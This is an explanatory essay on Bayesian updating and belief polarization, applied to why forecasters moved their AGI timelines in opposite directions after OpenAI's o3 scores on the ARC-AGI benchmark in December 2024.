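# Why observers update in opposite directions from the same AI release

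## How one result can move two forecasts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody knows when it will arrive, so forecasters rely on indirect evidence, much of it from the test results released with new models. People often draw opposite conclusions from the same results. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored up to 87.5% on a set of puzzles on which its earlier model GPT-4o had scored 5%. Some readers decided that AGI was nearer than they had thought. Others noticed that the top score had cost thousands of dollars per puzzle and took this as a sign that the method would not carry over to messier work.

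Two careful people can start with the same opinion, see the same result and update in opposite directions. Observers also diverge because one side reasons badly or because they started with different opinions, but probability theory gives fairly exact conditions for when they can diverge without either.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A person's *timeline* is their probability distribution over the date when AGI arrives, including the possibility that it never does. The examples below simplify this distribution to two hypotheses. "Short" is the hypothesis that AGI arrives by the end of 2030, and "long" is the hypothesis that it arrives later or never. A person's *prior* is the probability they give to short before seeing a result, and their *posterior* is the probability they give to it afterwards. The probabilities in the examples are invented for illustration.

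The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the result if that hypothesis is true, though in ordinary speech the word suggests the probability of the hypothesis itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrates the difference. About 57% of the Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, but only about 8% of Americans in that age group died that year. A forecaster's likelihood for short timelines is the probability of a result like this one if AGI is coming by 2030, not the probability of AGI by 2030 given the result.

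To get from one question to the other, a forecaster needs two likelihoods. Dividing the likelihood under short by the likelihood under long gives the *likelihood ratio*. The forecaster also needs odds, which are the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false, so that 25% becomes odds of 1 to 3. Bayes' rule, which goes back to the 18th-century British cleric Thomas Bayes, then takes a very simple form:

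**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

A ratio above 1 raises the probability of short, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. A result we would expect if AGI were close is therefore no evidence that AGI is close if we would expect it just as much otherwise. A result that looked improbable on both hypotheses can be strong evidence if it was much more improbable on one of them.

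### What happens when everyone shares the likelihoods

Suppose everyone agrees that a result had a probability of 0.30 under short and 0.10 under long, a likelihood ratio of 3. A sceptic with a 10% prior on short starts at odds of 1 to 9, which become 3 to 9, or 25%. An enthusiast with a 60% prior starts at 3 to 2, which becomes 9 to 2, or 82%. Both move towards short, as would anyone else who was not already certain.

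The gap between the two has also grown, from 50 percentage points to 57, but this means little because percentages compress differences near 0 and 100. Whether the gap grows or shrinks depends on where people start. With the same ratio of 3, a pair at 60% and 90% would end at 82% and 96%, and their gap would shrink from 30 points to about 15.

The logarithm of the odds is a better measure of distance because it turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains that, with logarithms to base 2, a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 adds one bit whatever the starting odds. A ratio of 3 to 1 adds about 1.58 bits. The sceptic moves from −3.17 to −1.58 and the enthusiast from 0.58 to 2.17. Both learned the same amount from the result, so the distance between them stays at 3.75 bits.

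The psychologists Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, proved the general point. They define "contrary updating" as a case in which two people, A and B, see the same data D and one person's probability for a hypothesis H goes up while the other's goes down. In symbols:

[P_A(H|D) − P_A(H)] × [P_B(H|D) − P_B(H)] < 0

*Opposite updating* means that two people shift their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence, whether away from each other or towards each other. In one illustration, two doctors disagree about which of two diseases a patient has, then both see a test result showing high cholesterol. If they agree on how probable that result is under each disease, they must also agree on which disease it favours, so they can't update in opposite directions, whatever their priors.

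This rules out different priors, probably the first explanation to come to mind for the o3 dispute. With two hypotheses and shared likelihoods, different priors can explain why optimists and sceptics ended up at different numbers, but not why one person's number rose and another's fell.

A disagreement about priors can cause opposite updating when two people divide probability differently within one of the hypotheses. "Long" timelines include both AGI in 2035 and AGI never, and a result might be quite probable in one case and very improbable in the other. Suppose two people agree that a result has a probability of 0.20 if AGI comes by 2030, 0.40 if it comes between 2031 and 2050, and 0.05 if it comes after that or never. Both give short timelines (AGI by 2030) 30%. The first person puts 60% on the middle period and 10% on the last, so the result lowers their probability of short timelines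 to 20%. The second puts 10% on the middle period and 60% on the last, so the result raises theirs to 46%. They agree on how probable the result is in each date range, but they move in opposite directions because the likelihood under "long" is an average over the last two ranges, which they weight differently.

People with different priors can agree on likelihoods, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when they know an objective probability, when they know how often such evidence turns up if the hypothesis is true, or when the hypothesis logically entails the evidence. Medicine often meets the second condition. Doctors can measure how often patients with a disease test positive and how often patients without it do. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a positive test. Nobody has a sample of worlds in which AGI arrived by 2030 to compare with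 worlds in which it did not, so the likelihoods in a dispute about timelines are judgements, and people can differ about them without having misread a known statistic.

### Equal priors, opposite moves

The next case, in which two observers do differ, involves *ARC-AGI*, a series of puzzle benchmarks, now in its third version, meant to be easy for people and to test how well AI handles unfamiliar tasks. The computer scientist François Chollet created the original format, in which the solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) stresses that the solver should need very little practice on such puzzles beforehand.

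*Test-time compute* is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. Mitchell contrasts a program that reads handwritten characters, which needs a lot of computation to train and almost none to use, with the chess computer Deep Blue, which had no training but searched through enormous numbers of positions during play. Models like o3 need a lot of computation for both. For its best ARC-AGI score, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and, as Mitchell understands it, gave the most common answer as its final one. Software that collects the attempts and picks the most common answer is a simple example of a *harness*, the program around a model during a test that controls the model's input, what information is kept for it and which tools it can use.

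Two observers, A and B, both start with a 30% probability on short timelines. They then see a model score high on a benchmark like ARC-AGI using a very large amount of test-time compute.

| | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for short | 30% | 30% |
| Probability of the result under short | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the result under long | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 0.5 |
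| Posterior for short | 56% | 18% |

Both observers start with odds of 3 to 7 for AGI by 2030, a probability of 30%. After seeing the same result, A multiplies those odds by 3 and gets 9 to 7, or about 56%, while B multiplies them by one half and gets 1.5 to 7, or about 18%.

A reasons that if AGI is only a few years off, machines should be starting to solve puzzles of this kind, and whether a machine can solve them at all matters more than the price.

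B counts this success on a hard test as evidence against fast progress because B considers how the model got its score as well as the score itself. B thinks that if AGI were close, models would already handle unfamiliar problems fairly easily, as a person does who glances at a few examples and sees the rule. In the short world, B therefore mostly expects high scores at modest cost. In the long world, B mostly expects low scores at any price, but also thinks it quite possible that a company without a better method will get a good score by paying for a very large number of attempts. B finds an expensive success improbable in both worlds but twice as probable in the long one, so this result moves B toward the long world. If the same model had reached the same score for a few cents a puzzle, B would have moved toward the short world.

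Real commentators have made arguments close to both. In *o3*, a discussion thread on the internet forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that a cost of thousands of dollars implied "brute force at extreme scale", a strategy that suits only well-posed problems whose solutions are easy to check. Another replied that human labour will keep its long-term value only if AI research hits a wall somewhere, and that o3 had ruled out a few of the places where the wall might have been. The sceptical comment provides much of B's argument, but not all of it. If brute force of this kind is about equally probable whether AGI is near or far, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and B's forecast should barely change. To reach 18%, B must also hold that an expensive success is more likely if AGI is far away than if it is near, which is a stronger claim and harder to defend.

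Observers can also interpret a high cost differently. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent training methods improve performance mainly by letting models use longer outputs, which makes running costs lastingly higher. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. Someone convinced by the reply has a reason to agree with A about what an expensive score means, but neither position provides a likelihood until someone quantifies it.

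A and B both give the result a probability of 0.10 if AGI is not coming by 2030. They disagree only about its probability if AGI is coming by then, which A puts at 0.30 and B at 0.05. If B put it above 0.10, B's forecast would rise too. Surprise is a poor guide to which way a forecast will move. A gave the result a 16% chance overall (0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.10) and B gave it 8.5%, so the machine's success surprised B more, even though B now thinks AGI is further off.

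Opposite updates can also bring two forecasts closer together. If the sceptic at 10% had A's likelihoods and the enthusiast at 60% had B's, they would finish at 25% and 43%, narrowing the gap between them from 50 percentage points to 18.

### Disagreements that only look like opposite updating

Much of the quarrelling after a release is between people who have updated in the same direction by different amounts. Suppose two people each give short timelines a 30% probability, and the first assigns the release a likelihood ratio of 3 while the second assigns it 1.2. The first moves to 56% and the second to 34%. The second will sound like a sceptic and may well argue with the first about hype, but both now think short timelines are more probable than they did before. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an essay on models that use more computation when answering, contains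 a typical small update, describing AGI timelines as "largely unchanged, but might be a year closer". This looks like dissent next to a much larger update, but it is also a move towards shorter timelines.

People can also keep a disagreement they had all along. The sceptic who has gone from 10% to 25% still thinks AGI by 2030 is unlikely, and will still argue with the enthusiast at 82%. An onlooker who hears only their argument after the release learns their current forecasts, but not which way either of them moved. Repeated surveys help a little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the latest wave of a panel that includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting). One question, about AI's effect on society by 2040, repeats a question from the first wave in the summer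 of 2025. But many models came out between those two waves, so a change in the answers cannot be attributed to any one of them.

Crowd forecasts are also weak because they average over their members. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that the forecast for strong AGI on the prediction site Metaculus moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. That shift could mean that nearly everyone became a little more cautious, or that a large group moved later while a smaller one moved earlier.

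Some praise and scorn moves no forecast. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a report by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and also denied that o3 was AGI. A hurried reader could quote either statement as the verdict of one camp. The two are consistent, since a person can deny that o3 is AGI while becoming more confident that AGI will arrive by 2030.

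Scorn for a release is just as unreliable a sign that someone has changed their forecast. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the public saw OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, as a massive flop, even though it was right on the existing trend in capabilities. A forecaster who had already assumed that the trend would continue could share the public's disappointment with the product and have no reason to change their forecast. The disappointment reflects an update only if the forecaster now gives AGI by 2030 a lower probability than they did the day before the release, and most commentary includes neither figure.

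## How background assumptions change what a result means

Observers A and B disagreed about how probable an expensive benchmark win would be if AGI were coming by 2030. The answer depends on how AGI would arrive. Expensive wins would be common beforehand if companies got there by spending vastly more on present methods, but rare if somebody found a cheap new method that learns from a few examples. "AGI by 2030" doesn't specify which of these would happen, and the "long" hypothesis is even vaguer.

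Each hypothesis is therefore a bundle of more specific stories, and its likelihood is an average over them. If h₁ to hₙ are the stories that make up "long", with no overlaps and nothing left out, and E is the result, then:

**P(E | long) = P(E | h₁) × P(h₁ | long) + … + P(E | hₙ) × P(hₙ | long)**

Each term is the probability of the result under one story, multiplied by that story's weight. The weight is the probability an observer would give the story if they learned that "long" was true, and it is part of their prior opinions. The same formula holds for "short".

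### Shared likelihoods, opposite moves

The earlier example with three ranges of dates used this fact to split two people who both began at 30%. It can also split an optimist and a sceptic who start far apart. Suppose, again with invented figures, that both accept the following probabilities for a costly benchmark win:

| | AGI by 2030 | AGI in 2031–2045 | AGI after 2045 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
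| Probability of a costly win | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Optimist before | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Optimist after | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| Sceptic before | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Sceptic after | 8.5% | 17% | 74.5% |

The high figure in the last column depends on B's assumption that laboratories without a method for general learning will use compute to get good scores. B also assumes that in the middle period, laboratories have promising new methods that aren't yet strong enough to win, and use their compute on those.

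The optimist gave the costly win an overall probability of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.35. AGI by 2030 contributes 0.20 of that, or 57%. The sceptic's total is 0.47, of which AGI by 2030 contributes 0.04, or 8.5%. The optimist's forecast rose from 50% to 57% and the sceptic's fell from 10% to 8.5%, although they agree on every number in the first row.

Suppose an interviewer asks each of them only how probable the costly win was under "long". The optimist, who puts most of "long" in the middle period, answers 0.30. The sceptic, who puts more than half of it after 2045, answers 0.48. Both give 0.4 under "short", so their likelihood ratios are 1.33 and 0.84. The two differ only in how probable they think each period is, but the interviewer would report a dispute about likelihoods.

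Disputes about timelines can come from priors even when they appear as differences in likelihoods. Observers who share likelihoods can't update in opposite directions, so different priors on "short" and "long" alone can't explain opposite updates. But different priors on the stories inside each hypothesis can explain them entirely. Suppose A and B agree that a costly win has a probability of 0.5 if spending leads to AGI and practically zero in the other stories under "short". If A gives the spending story 60% of "short" and B gives it 10%, their likelihoods under "short" are 0.30 and 0.05. If each story were detailed enough to settle whether the win would happen, every likelihood would be 0 or 1 and the whole dispute would be about priors.

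Whether a dispute is about priors or likelihoods depends on how finely the parties divide the possibilities. If they can find a division at which they accept the same likelihoods, they should stop arguing about the benchmark and argue about whether to give AGI after 2045 a probability of 10% or 50%. Most of the evidence on that question has nothing to do with this release. If they still disagree about how often laboratories without general learning would get a high score by spending money on the benchmark, they have a narrower question about how laboratories behave, which the history of spending on benchmarks can help answer.

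One worry is that people will invent explanations after the fact. A sceptic who wants to lower a forecast can nearly always think of a late-AGI world in which the latest result would be expected. But if a costly win counts as evidence against AGI by 2030, the absence of one must count as evidence for it. The sceptic in the table would therefore have had to move up from 10% to about 11% if no such win had occurred.

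### How far one shared result can push people apart

Economists have studied the same pattern in politics. When a policy fails, some citizens want to reverse it and others want to take it further. *Political Polarization* (Dixit and Weibull, 2006) offers an explanation consistent with Bayesian reasoning. If the possible policies lie on a line, failure is probable when the best policy is far to either side of the one tried, and improbable when it is close. People who already leaned to one side can then take the failure as support for going further that way.

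Dixit and Weibull also showed that observers can't update in opposite directions from evidence with a "monotone likelihood ratio", as Danenberg (2025) explains in *Bayesian Polarization*. Here, that means a result whose probability steadily rises or steadily falls as the date of AGI gets later. The probability of the costly win instead drops from 0.4 to 0.2 and then climbs to 0.7. If the probabilities had been 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, both forecasts of AGI by 2030 would have fallen. Anyone who wants to contest the sceptic's reasoning could therefore ask why costly wins should be rarer if AGI arrives in 2040 than if it arrives in 2029.

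A result can't push two people's entire timelines apart if they use Bayes' rule, share the likelihoods and regard the same dates as possible. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff proved this for any finite set of ordered possibilities in *Polarization and Ambiguity* (2013). Under these conditions, a result that changes either forecast can't make AGI by every cut-off date at least as probable as before for the person with the earlier forecast and at most as probable as before for the other. With three periods, the optimist's whole forecast can move earlier only if the first period gains probability and the last loses it, so the result must be more probable if AGI arrives in the first period than in the last. For the sceptic's whole forecast to move later, the reverse must hold. Shared likelihoods can't meet both conditions, and if the result is equally probable in both periods, neither person's whole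 forecast can move earlier or later.

In the example, the split disappears if one asks about 2045 instead of 2030. The optimist's probability of AGI by 2045 falls from 90% to 80% and the sceptic's from 50% to about 26%, so both now think AGI by that date is less likely. But their median dates still move apart. The optimist's median moves slightly earlier from the end of 2030, while the sceptic's moves later from the end of 2045. Dixit and Weibull's own examples are somewhat similar. According to Danenberg, Baliga and colleagues pointed out that people's average estimates diverge in those examples but their whole distributions don't. A survey that records only medians, or only one cut-off year, can therefore show opposite updating that a different summary of the same forecasts would not.

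This limit covers beliefs about a single ordered quantity, such as a date. Danenberg shows that people can move apart on several questions at once when they learn that the questions are linked. His simplest example, applied to AI, uses the claims that AGI will arrive by 2030 and that present training methods will carry over to unfamiliar work. An optimist gives each claim 62.5%, made up of 37.5% for both being true and 25% for that claim alone, which leaves 12.5% for neither. A sceptic swaps the figures for both and neither, and so gives each claim 37.5%. The two then learn that the claims are either both true or both false, but not which. The optimist rules out the cases where only one claim is true and rises to 75% on each, while the sceptic does the same and falls to 25%. A release that convinced everyone that AGI by 2030 depends on present methods, without showing whether those methods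 will suffice, would have the same effect.

### Networks that allow opposite updating

Jern and colleagues worked out more generally which additional beliefs can lead people to update in opposite directions. They used Bayesian networks, diagrams with a node for each variable and arrows that show which variables directly affect the probabilities of others. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. A node with no incoming arrows is a root, and its table is a prior.

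The networks contain a hypothesis H with two possible values, the data D and at most one further variable V. Two people agree on the arrows and all the conditional probabilities, and can differ only in their priors for the root variables. The condition is this strict because people who also disagree about the conditional probabilities can obviously draw very different conclusions.

Two people cannot update in opposite directions if every path from a root to D passes through H. V might be a cause of H, for instance, or an intermediate step between H and D. Once H is fixed, nothing the two people differ on affects D, so they have the same likelihoods. *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2009) gives a compact proof. For two people to move in opposite directions, P(D | H true) − P(D | H false) must be positive for one and negative for the other, which is impossible if they share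 the same likelihoods.

Three arrangements leave a path from a root to D that avoids H. For each of them, the 2009 paper reports how often opposite updating occurred when a computer filled in the probabilities at random:

| Arrangement | Illustration | Trials with opposite updating |
|---|---|---|
| V and H each affect D | Two spectators see that white is winning a chess game but disagree about who is playing white | 10–18% |
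| V affects H and D, and H also affects D | Two people with different worldviews disagree about what a safely contained nuclear breakdown implies | 13–16% |
| V affects H and D, which have no direct link | The date of AGI settles whether it comes by 2030 and also affects the result of a test | 0% if V has two values, 20–23% if it has four |

The costly win belongs in the last row, with the period of arrival as V. The example needs at least three periods. With only two, the evidence would favour the same period for every observer, and because they all agree which period goes with which hypothesis, they would all update in the same direction.

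Each simulation had 20,000 trials. In each trial, the program drew one set of conditional probabilities for both people and a separate set of priors for each. The ranges in the table come from drawing the numbers in two ways, one uniform and one favouring values near 0 and 1. Half of the opposite updates moved the pair together and half moved them apart. Any of these structures that allows people to converge from opposite directions also allows them to diverge, which undermines the common view that reasonable people can only converge.

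The simulations show that opposite updating doesn't require carefully chosen numbers. They can't show how often it happens in real disputes, because people's opinions about AI aren't random draws and the program counted any change larger than 0.00001. In *Apparent Bias*, Benoît and Dubra (2019) go further and argue that polarization in real populations is often what one should expect from unbiased Bayesians.

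### The chess network redrawn for an AI release

The 2009 paper applies the first arrangement to a job candidate whose CV mentions an entry in a directory of notable people. The entry is a good sign if the directory is reputable and a bad sign if it isn't, because the people who pad their CVs with such things are mostly unqualified.

A benchmark can play the part of the directory. Let H be AGI by 2030, let D be a high score by a new model, and let V be the assumption that the benchmark measures general ability. Both observers accept these invented probabilities of a high score:

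| | AGI by 2030 | AGI later or never |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark measures general ability | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| It does not | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The bottom row corresponds to the padded CV. If a model can score highly on a benchmark without general ability, the companies with the most reason to tune their models to it are those with no stronger evidence of their models' ability.

Both observers start at 30% for AGI by 2030. The first is 90% sure that the benchmark measures general ability. Averaged over that uncertainty, the probability of a high score is 0.56 if AGI arrives by 2030 and 0.13 if it doesn't, so the first observer's forecast rises to 65%. The second gives the benchmark only a 20% chance of measuring general ability. For this observer the corresponding probabilities are 0.28 and 0.34, so the forecast falls to 26%. With these numbers, anyone who gives the benchmark less than about a 29%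 chance of measuring general ability will lower their forecast. The high score also makes both observers slightly less confident in the benchmark, from 90% to 87% and from 20% to 16%, because with a starting forecast of 30%, a high score was more probable on a benchmark that doesn't measure general ability (0.34) than on one that does (0.25).

The two began with the same opinion about AGI and disagreed only about the quality of a source. Henderson (2026), in *Polarization and Disagreement*, describes a general result from work with Alexander Gebharter. Differences in trust can make people's opinions diverge even if they start with the same attitude to the hypothesis and agree on everything else.

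Distrust of a benchmark, however, makes an update smaller but doesn't by itself reverse it. If the bottom row were 0.4 and 0.4, a bad benchmark would be uninformative, and the distrustful observer's estimate would still rise from 30% to 36%. To reverse the update, the observer also needs a premise like B's, that high scores on bad tests are more common when AGI is far away.

Jern and colleagues used the same arrangement to reinterpret a well-known 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty both grew more confident after reading one study on each side. In their model, V is whether expert opinion holds that the penalty deters crime. Studies usually reach the correct answer when the experts are right, but are no better than a coin toss when the experts are wrong, because of researchers' biases. A conflicting pair of studies is therefore evidence that the experts are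 wrong. Alice is 80% sure that the penalty deters crime and thinks most experts disagree with her, so the conflicting pair raises her confidence to about 88%. Bob holds the opposite opinions on both questions, and his confidence falls from 20% to 12%. Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment did not rule out this explanation, not that the participants actually reasoned this way.

### When a failed prediction has two possible culprits

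The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that scientists never test a hypothesis on its own, because they also need background assumptions, such as how their instruments work, to derive a prediction from it. When the prediction fails, they know that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which.

Suppose a sceptic believes h, that present methods can't handle unfamiliar tasks, and also a, that a certain benchmark consists of unfamiliar tasks. Together they imply that today's models will fail the benchmark. Then a model passes. The philosopher Michael Strevens has given a Bayesian treatment of this predicament. If the result does nothing except show that h and a can't both be true, the sceptic should remove that combination and rescale what remains:

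**P(h | result) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(h) × P(a | h))**

Suppose two sceptics are both 80% sure of h, the claim that present methods are limited, and regard a, the assumption that the tasks were unfamiliar, as independent of it. The first starts out 90% sure of a. After the pass, their confidence falls to 29% in h and 64% in a. The second starts out only 50% sure of a, and their confidence falls to 67% in h and 17% in a. Both follow the rule, but the same pass leads the first to largely abandon the claim about present methods, while the second keeps it and largely stops believing that the benchmark's tasks were unfamiliar.

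The right-hand side of the formula can never exceed P(h), so a refuted prediction can't raise the probability of a hypothesis, though it may lower it very little if the observer had weak confidence in the auxiliary assumption. Duhem's problem in this form therefore explains why observers update by very different amounts in the same direction. A sceptic who becomes more convinced of h after the release must be relying on a further assumption, such as that companies without general methods are especially likely to win on familiar tasks.

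### The diagnosis experiment

All of this describes what ideal reasoners would do. To test whether people do anything similar, Jern and colleagues gave 417 online participants a medical puzzle with invented diseases. The patient had one of four diseases, two of them "allozedic" (L1 and L2) and two "hypozedic" (Y1 and Y2). A chart showed how common each disease had been among earlier patients with the same symptoms. Participants said which class they thought was more likely and how sure they were, then saw two conflicting test results and answered again.

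In a simplified version in the paper, a doctor starts with probabilities of 5% for L1, 30% for L2, 40% for Y1 and 25% for Y2, so the hypozedic class (Y1 and Y2) starts at 65%. A test names the right disease 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. If one test indicates L1 and another Y1, the doctor should mostly discount the L1 result, because L1 was rare to begin with, and the probability of the hypozedic class rises to about 82%. A doctor with the mirror-image starting probabilities should become equally sure of the allozedic class after the same two tests. If the tests indicate L2 and Y2 instead, the first doctor's probability for the hypozedic class should drop to 50%.

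The experiment had three conditions. The tests should have made people surer of their first answer in one condition and less sure in another. In the control, the tests named only the two classes and should have changed nothing. The researchers also reminded some participants that the tests couldn't both be accurate and asked them to pick the more credible one. Among these participants, 43% became surer when they should have, against 22% of the controls, and 63% became less sure when they should have, against 39% of the controls. The differences were in the same direction among those who weren't asked to pick. But when people in that group should have become surer, their most common response was to become less sure, at 40%. Jern and colleagues reasonably describe the results as "qualified" support for the model.

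Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated the experiment with 314 people in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (2025). Again, among people who should have become surer, more did so than in the control group (45% against 31%). But their average change in certainty was no larger than the control group's, while people who should have become less sure did so substantially. A second study with 1,206 people and different cover stories had the same outcome. Of the models they compared, the one that best matched the answers could represent only two possibilities at a time.

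A person who can hold only two possibilities in mind will struggle to average over the scenarios within "short" and "long". Professional forecasters, who have days to think about a release, may do better than online volunteers working from a chart of fictional diseases. Still, the volunteers tended to diverge less than they should have under the model, so the model does not by itself explain why disagreements after a release often look so large.

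## The o3 result of December 2024

People who argued about o3 could choose from a score, a cost, a note about training data and several other benchmarks, whereas the volunteers in the diagnosis experiment all looked at the same two test results. Much of the disagreement about o3 came from which of these pieces of evidence people thought important.

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, in the last of twelve daily events. ARC Prize presented o3's scores at the event alongside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The company didn't release the model that day, so nearly everyone who had an opinion about it relied on published figures.

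### What ARC Prize tested

ARC Prize tested o3 on 400 public puzzles and on 100 "semi-private" ones, which help show whether a model has merely learned the published material. OpenAI directed ARC Prize to use two settings, one with six attempts per puzzle and one with 1,024.

| | Six attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the semi-private puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on the public puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |
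| Tokens used on the semi-private puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Minutes per semi-private puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |

Both settings averaged about 56,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) per attempt, so the larger run used its roughly 172 times more compute to make more attempts of the same length. Those extra attempts raised the semi-private score by about 12 percentage points. The smaller run, with six attempts, had already achieved most of the gain over GPT-4o's 5%. It also stayed within the $10,000 limit for ARC Prize's public leaderboard, where it took first place.

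OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training set, or about 300 puzzles. It gave no further details, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. An OpenAI researcher said publicly that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data and that the company had not tuned the finished model for the test.

### Three prices for the same run

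OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, so ARC Prize had to assume one. It changed the assumption twice.

| Date of estimate | Price assumed | Six attempts, per puzzle | 1,024 attempts, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Provisional, about $60 per million tokens | $20 | About $3,000 |
| March 2025 | That of o1-pro, about $600 per million | $200 | About $30,000 |
| December 2025 | That of o3-pro, $80 per million | $26 | $4,560 |

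The first two prices per million tokens come from dividing the cost of the six-attempt run by its token count. Ord (2025) explained in a thread on X that ARC Prize made the first change after noticing that its provisional price was only a tenth of what OpenAI charged for o1-pro, an older and weaker model. ARC Prize switched to the o1-pro price until OpenAI published one for o3. Ord inferred the $30,000 himself, presuming that the cost of the larger run, which ARC Prize had dropped from its chart, had also risen tenfold. The figure then appeared in articles such as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*.

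The token count is a steadier measure than the dollar cost, because the larger run used 57 million tokens per puzzle under all three estimates. A reader who took the dollar cost as evidence about AGI would have had to revise their view sharply in March 2025 and reverse most of that revision that December, although nobody had learned anything new about how much work the model did. The larger run was still expensive under all three estimates. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle, so on its latest estimate o3 cost about five times as much as a person when it made six attempts per puzzle and about 900 times as much when it made 1,024. Later models did similar work for far less.

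### Chollet's step-function increase

ARC Prize's report called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". Willison (2024), a software developer, quoted the passage on his blog that day and credited it to Chollet. The report says OpenAI's GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%, and that readers should revise all their intuitions about what AI can do.

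Chollet thinks large language models (LLMs) store millions of small programs learned from human writing, and that a prompt fetches one and runs it. Such a system can become very skilful at tasks that resemble its training data, but it can't put together a new program for a new task. He designed ARC-AGI to require that ability. Crude software that tried one program after another had scored up to 50% on it years earlier, while GPT-4o, despite all its knowledge, scored 5%. When o3 scored 75.7%, Chollet concluded that it must be doing something its predecessors couldn't. He guessed that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning and used a second model to judge which were promising, but he said outsiders could only speculate about the details.

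He also made two claims that a sceptic could welcome. He didn't think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. And he said that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to these scores, so scaling up the methods of 2019 to 2023 was not enough and further progress would depend on new ideas. On 6 January 2025 he added on Bluesky that ARC-AGI-1 was the most basic test of its kind possible, and that passing it showed a system had some ability to handle unfamiliar problems but gave little indication of how much.

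How this changes the odds of AGI by 2030 depends on how someone had expected AGI to arrive. Someone who expected it to come from ever larger versions of GPT-4 had some reason to lose confidence in that route, while someone who thought it needed a new method, possibly decades away, had just seen a candidate for one. Chollet's own account fits the second person better, which suggests a likelihood ratio above 1. He gave no date for AGI before or after the result, though he did expect the cost of these abilities to become competitive with human labour "within a fairly short timeline".

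### Marcus and the practice puzzles

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, accepted that the test had followed the benchmark's rules but objected to the impression the livestream had left. An average viewer might have thought that o3 had seen only a few sample items before the test, as a person would have, when OpenAI had trained it on what Marcus believed were hundreds of public examples. Nobody had tested the same model without that training, which would have been the informative experiment. Marcus also complained that graphs from OpenAI and Chollet left out competing systems, including one from Jacob Andreas's laboratory at MIT that had scored about halfway between o3 and its predecessor o1. The omission made o3's lead look larger than it was.

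Marcus's argument depends on the assumption that practice could account for much of the score. If so, a company might have produced this result about as easily whether AGI is close or far away, and the likelihood ratio would be near 1. That fits his conclusion that nobody would know how important the advance was until outside scientists had examined it. He denied that o3 was AGI but did not say that his timeline had changed. He later counted o3 as support for neurosymbolic AI, the combination of neural networks with explicit symbols that he has long favoured.

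There is some evidence against the practice explanation. The best entry on the benchmark's hidden test in mid-2024, by Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, had trained on millions of artificial puzzles and scored 34%. If practice were the main cause of high scores, o3 should not have scored more than twice as high after training on about 300 puzzles. The two systems took different versions of the test and differed in nearly everything else, so the comparison is imperfect, but it makes it hard to believe that practice alone explains most of o3's score.

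Marcus also quotes Thom Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, who had expected or hoped that systems nearing AGI would no longer need training on a specific task. Wolf came about as close as anyone in the dispute to stating a likelihood. He was in effect saying that a success that depends on such training is improbable if AGI is near. He didn't add the second premise that observer B needed, that such a success is more probable if AGI is far off.

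### Forty-three million words

Ord made his first case in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (January 2025). The chart published with o3's scores had a logarithmic cost axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width, so a very large difference in spending looked modest. The larger o3 run had used more than 1,000 times as much compute as o1's cheapest setting, and the chart had no results for the two models at the same cost. Ord estimated that the cost of a given performance falls about fourfold a year, which would close a thousandfold gap in five years. He therefore saw the 87.5% score as an early look at what ordinary progress should make affordable around 2030, and thought it a mistake to attribute the jump to the three months between o1 and o3.

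Ord concluded that the data was "only weak evidence" and that people shouldn't change their views on AI progress much because of it. This assumes that a company can buy an early look at future performance whether or not AGI is coming soon. His rough trend lines suggested that o3 did more than o1 for the same money, though he couldn't be sure.

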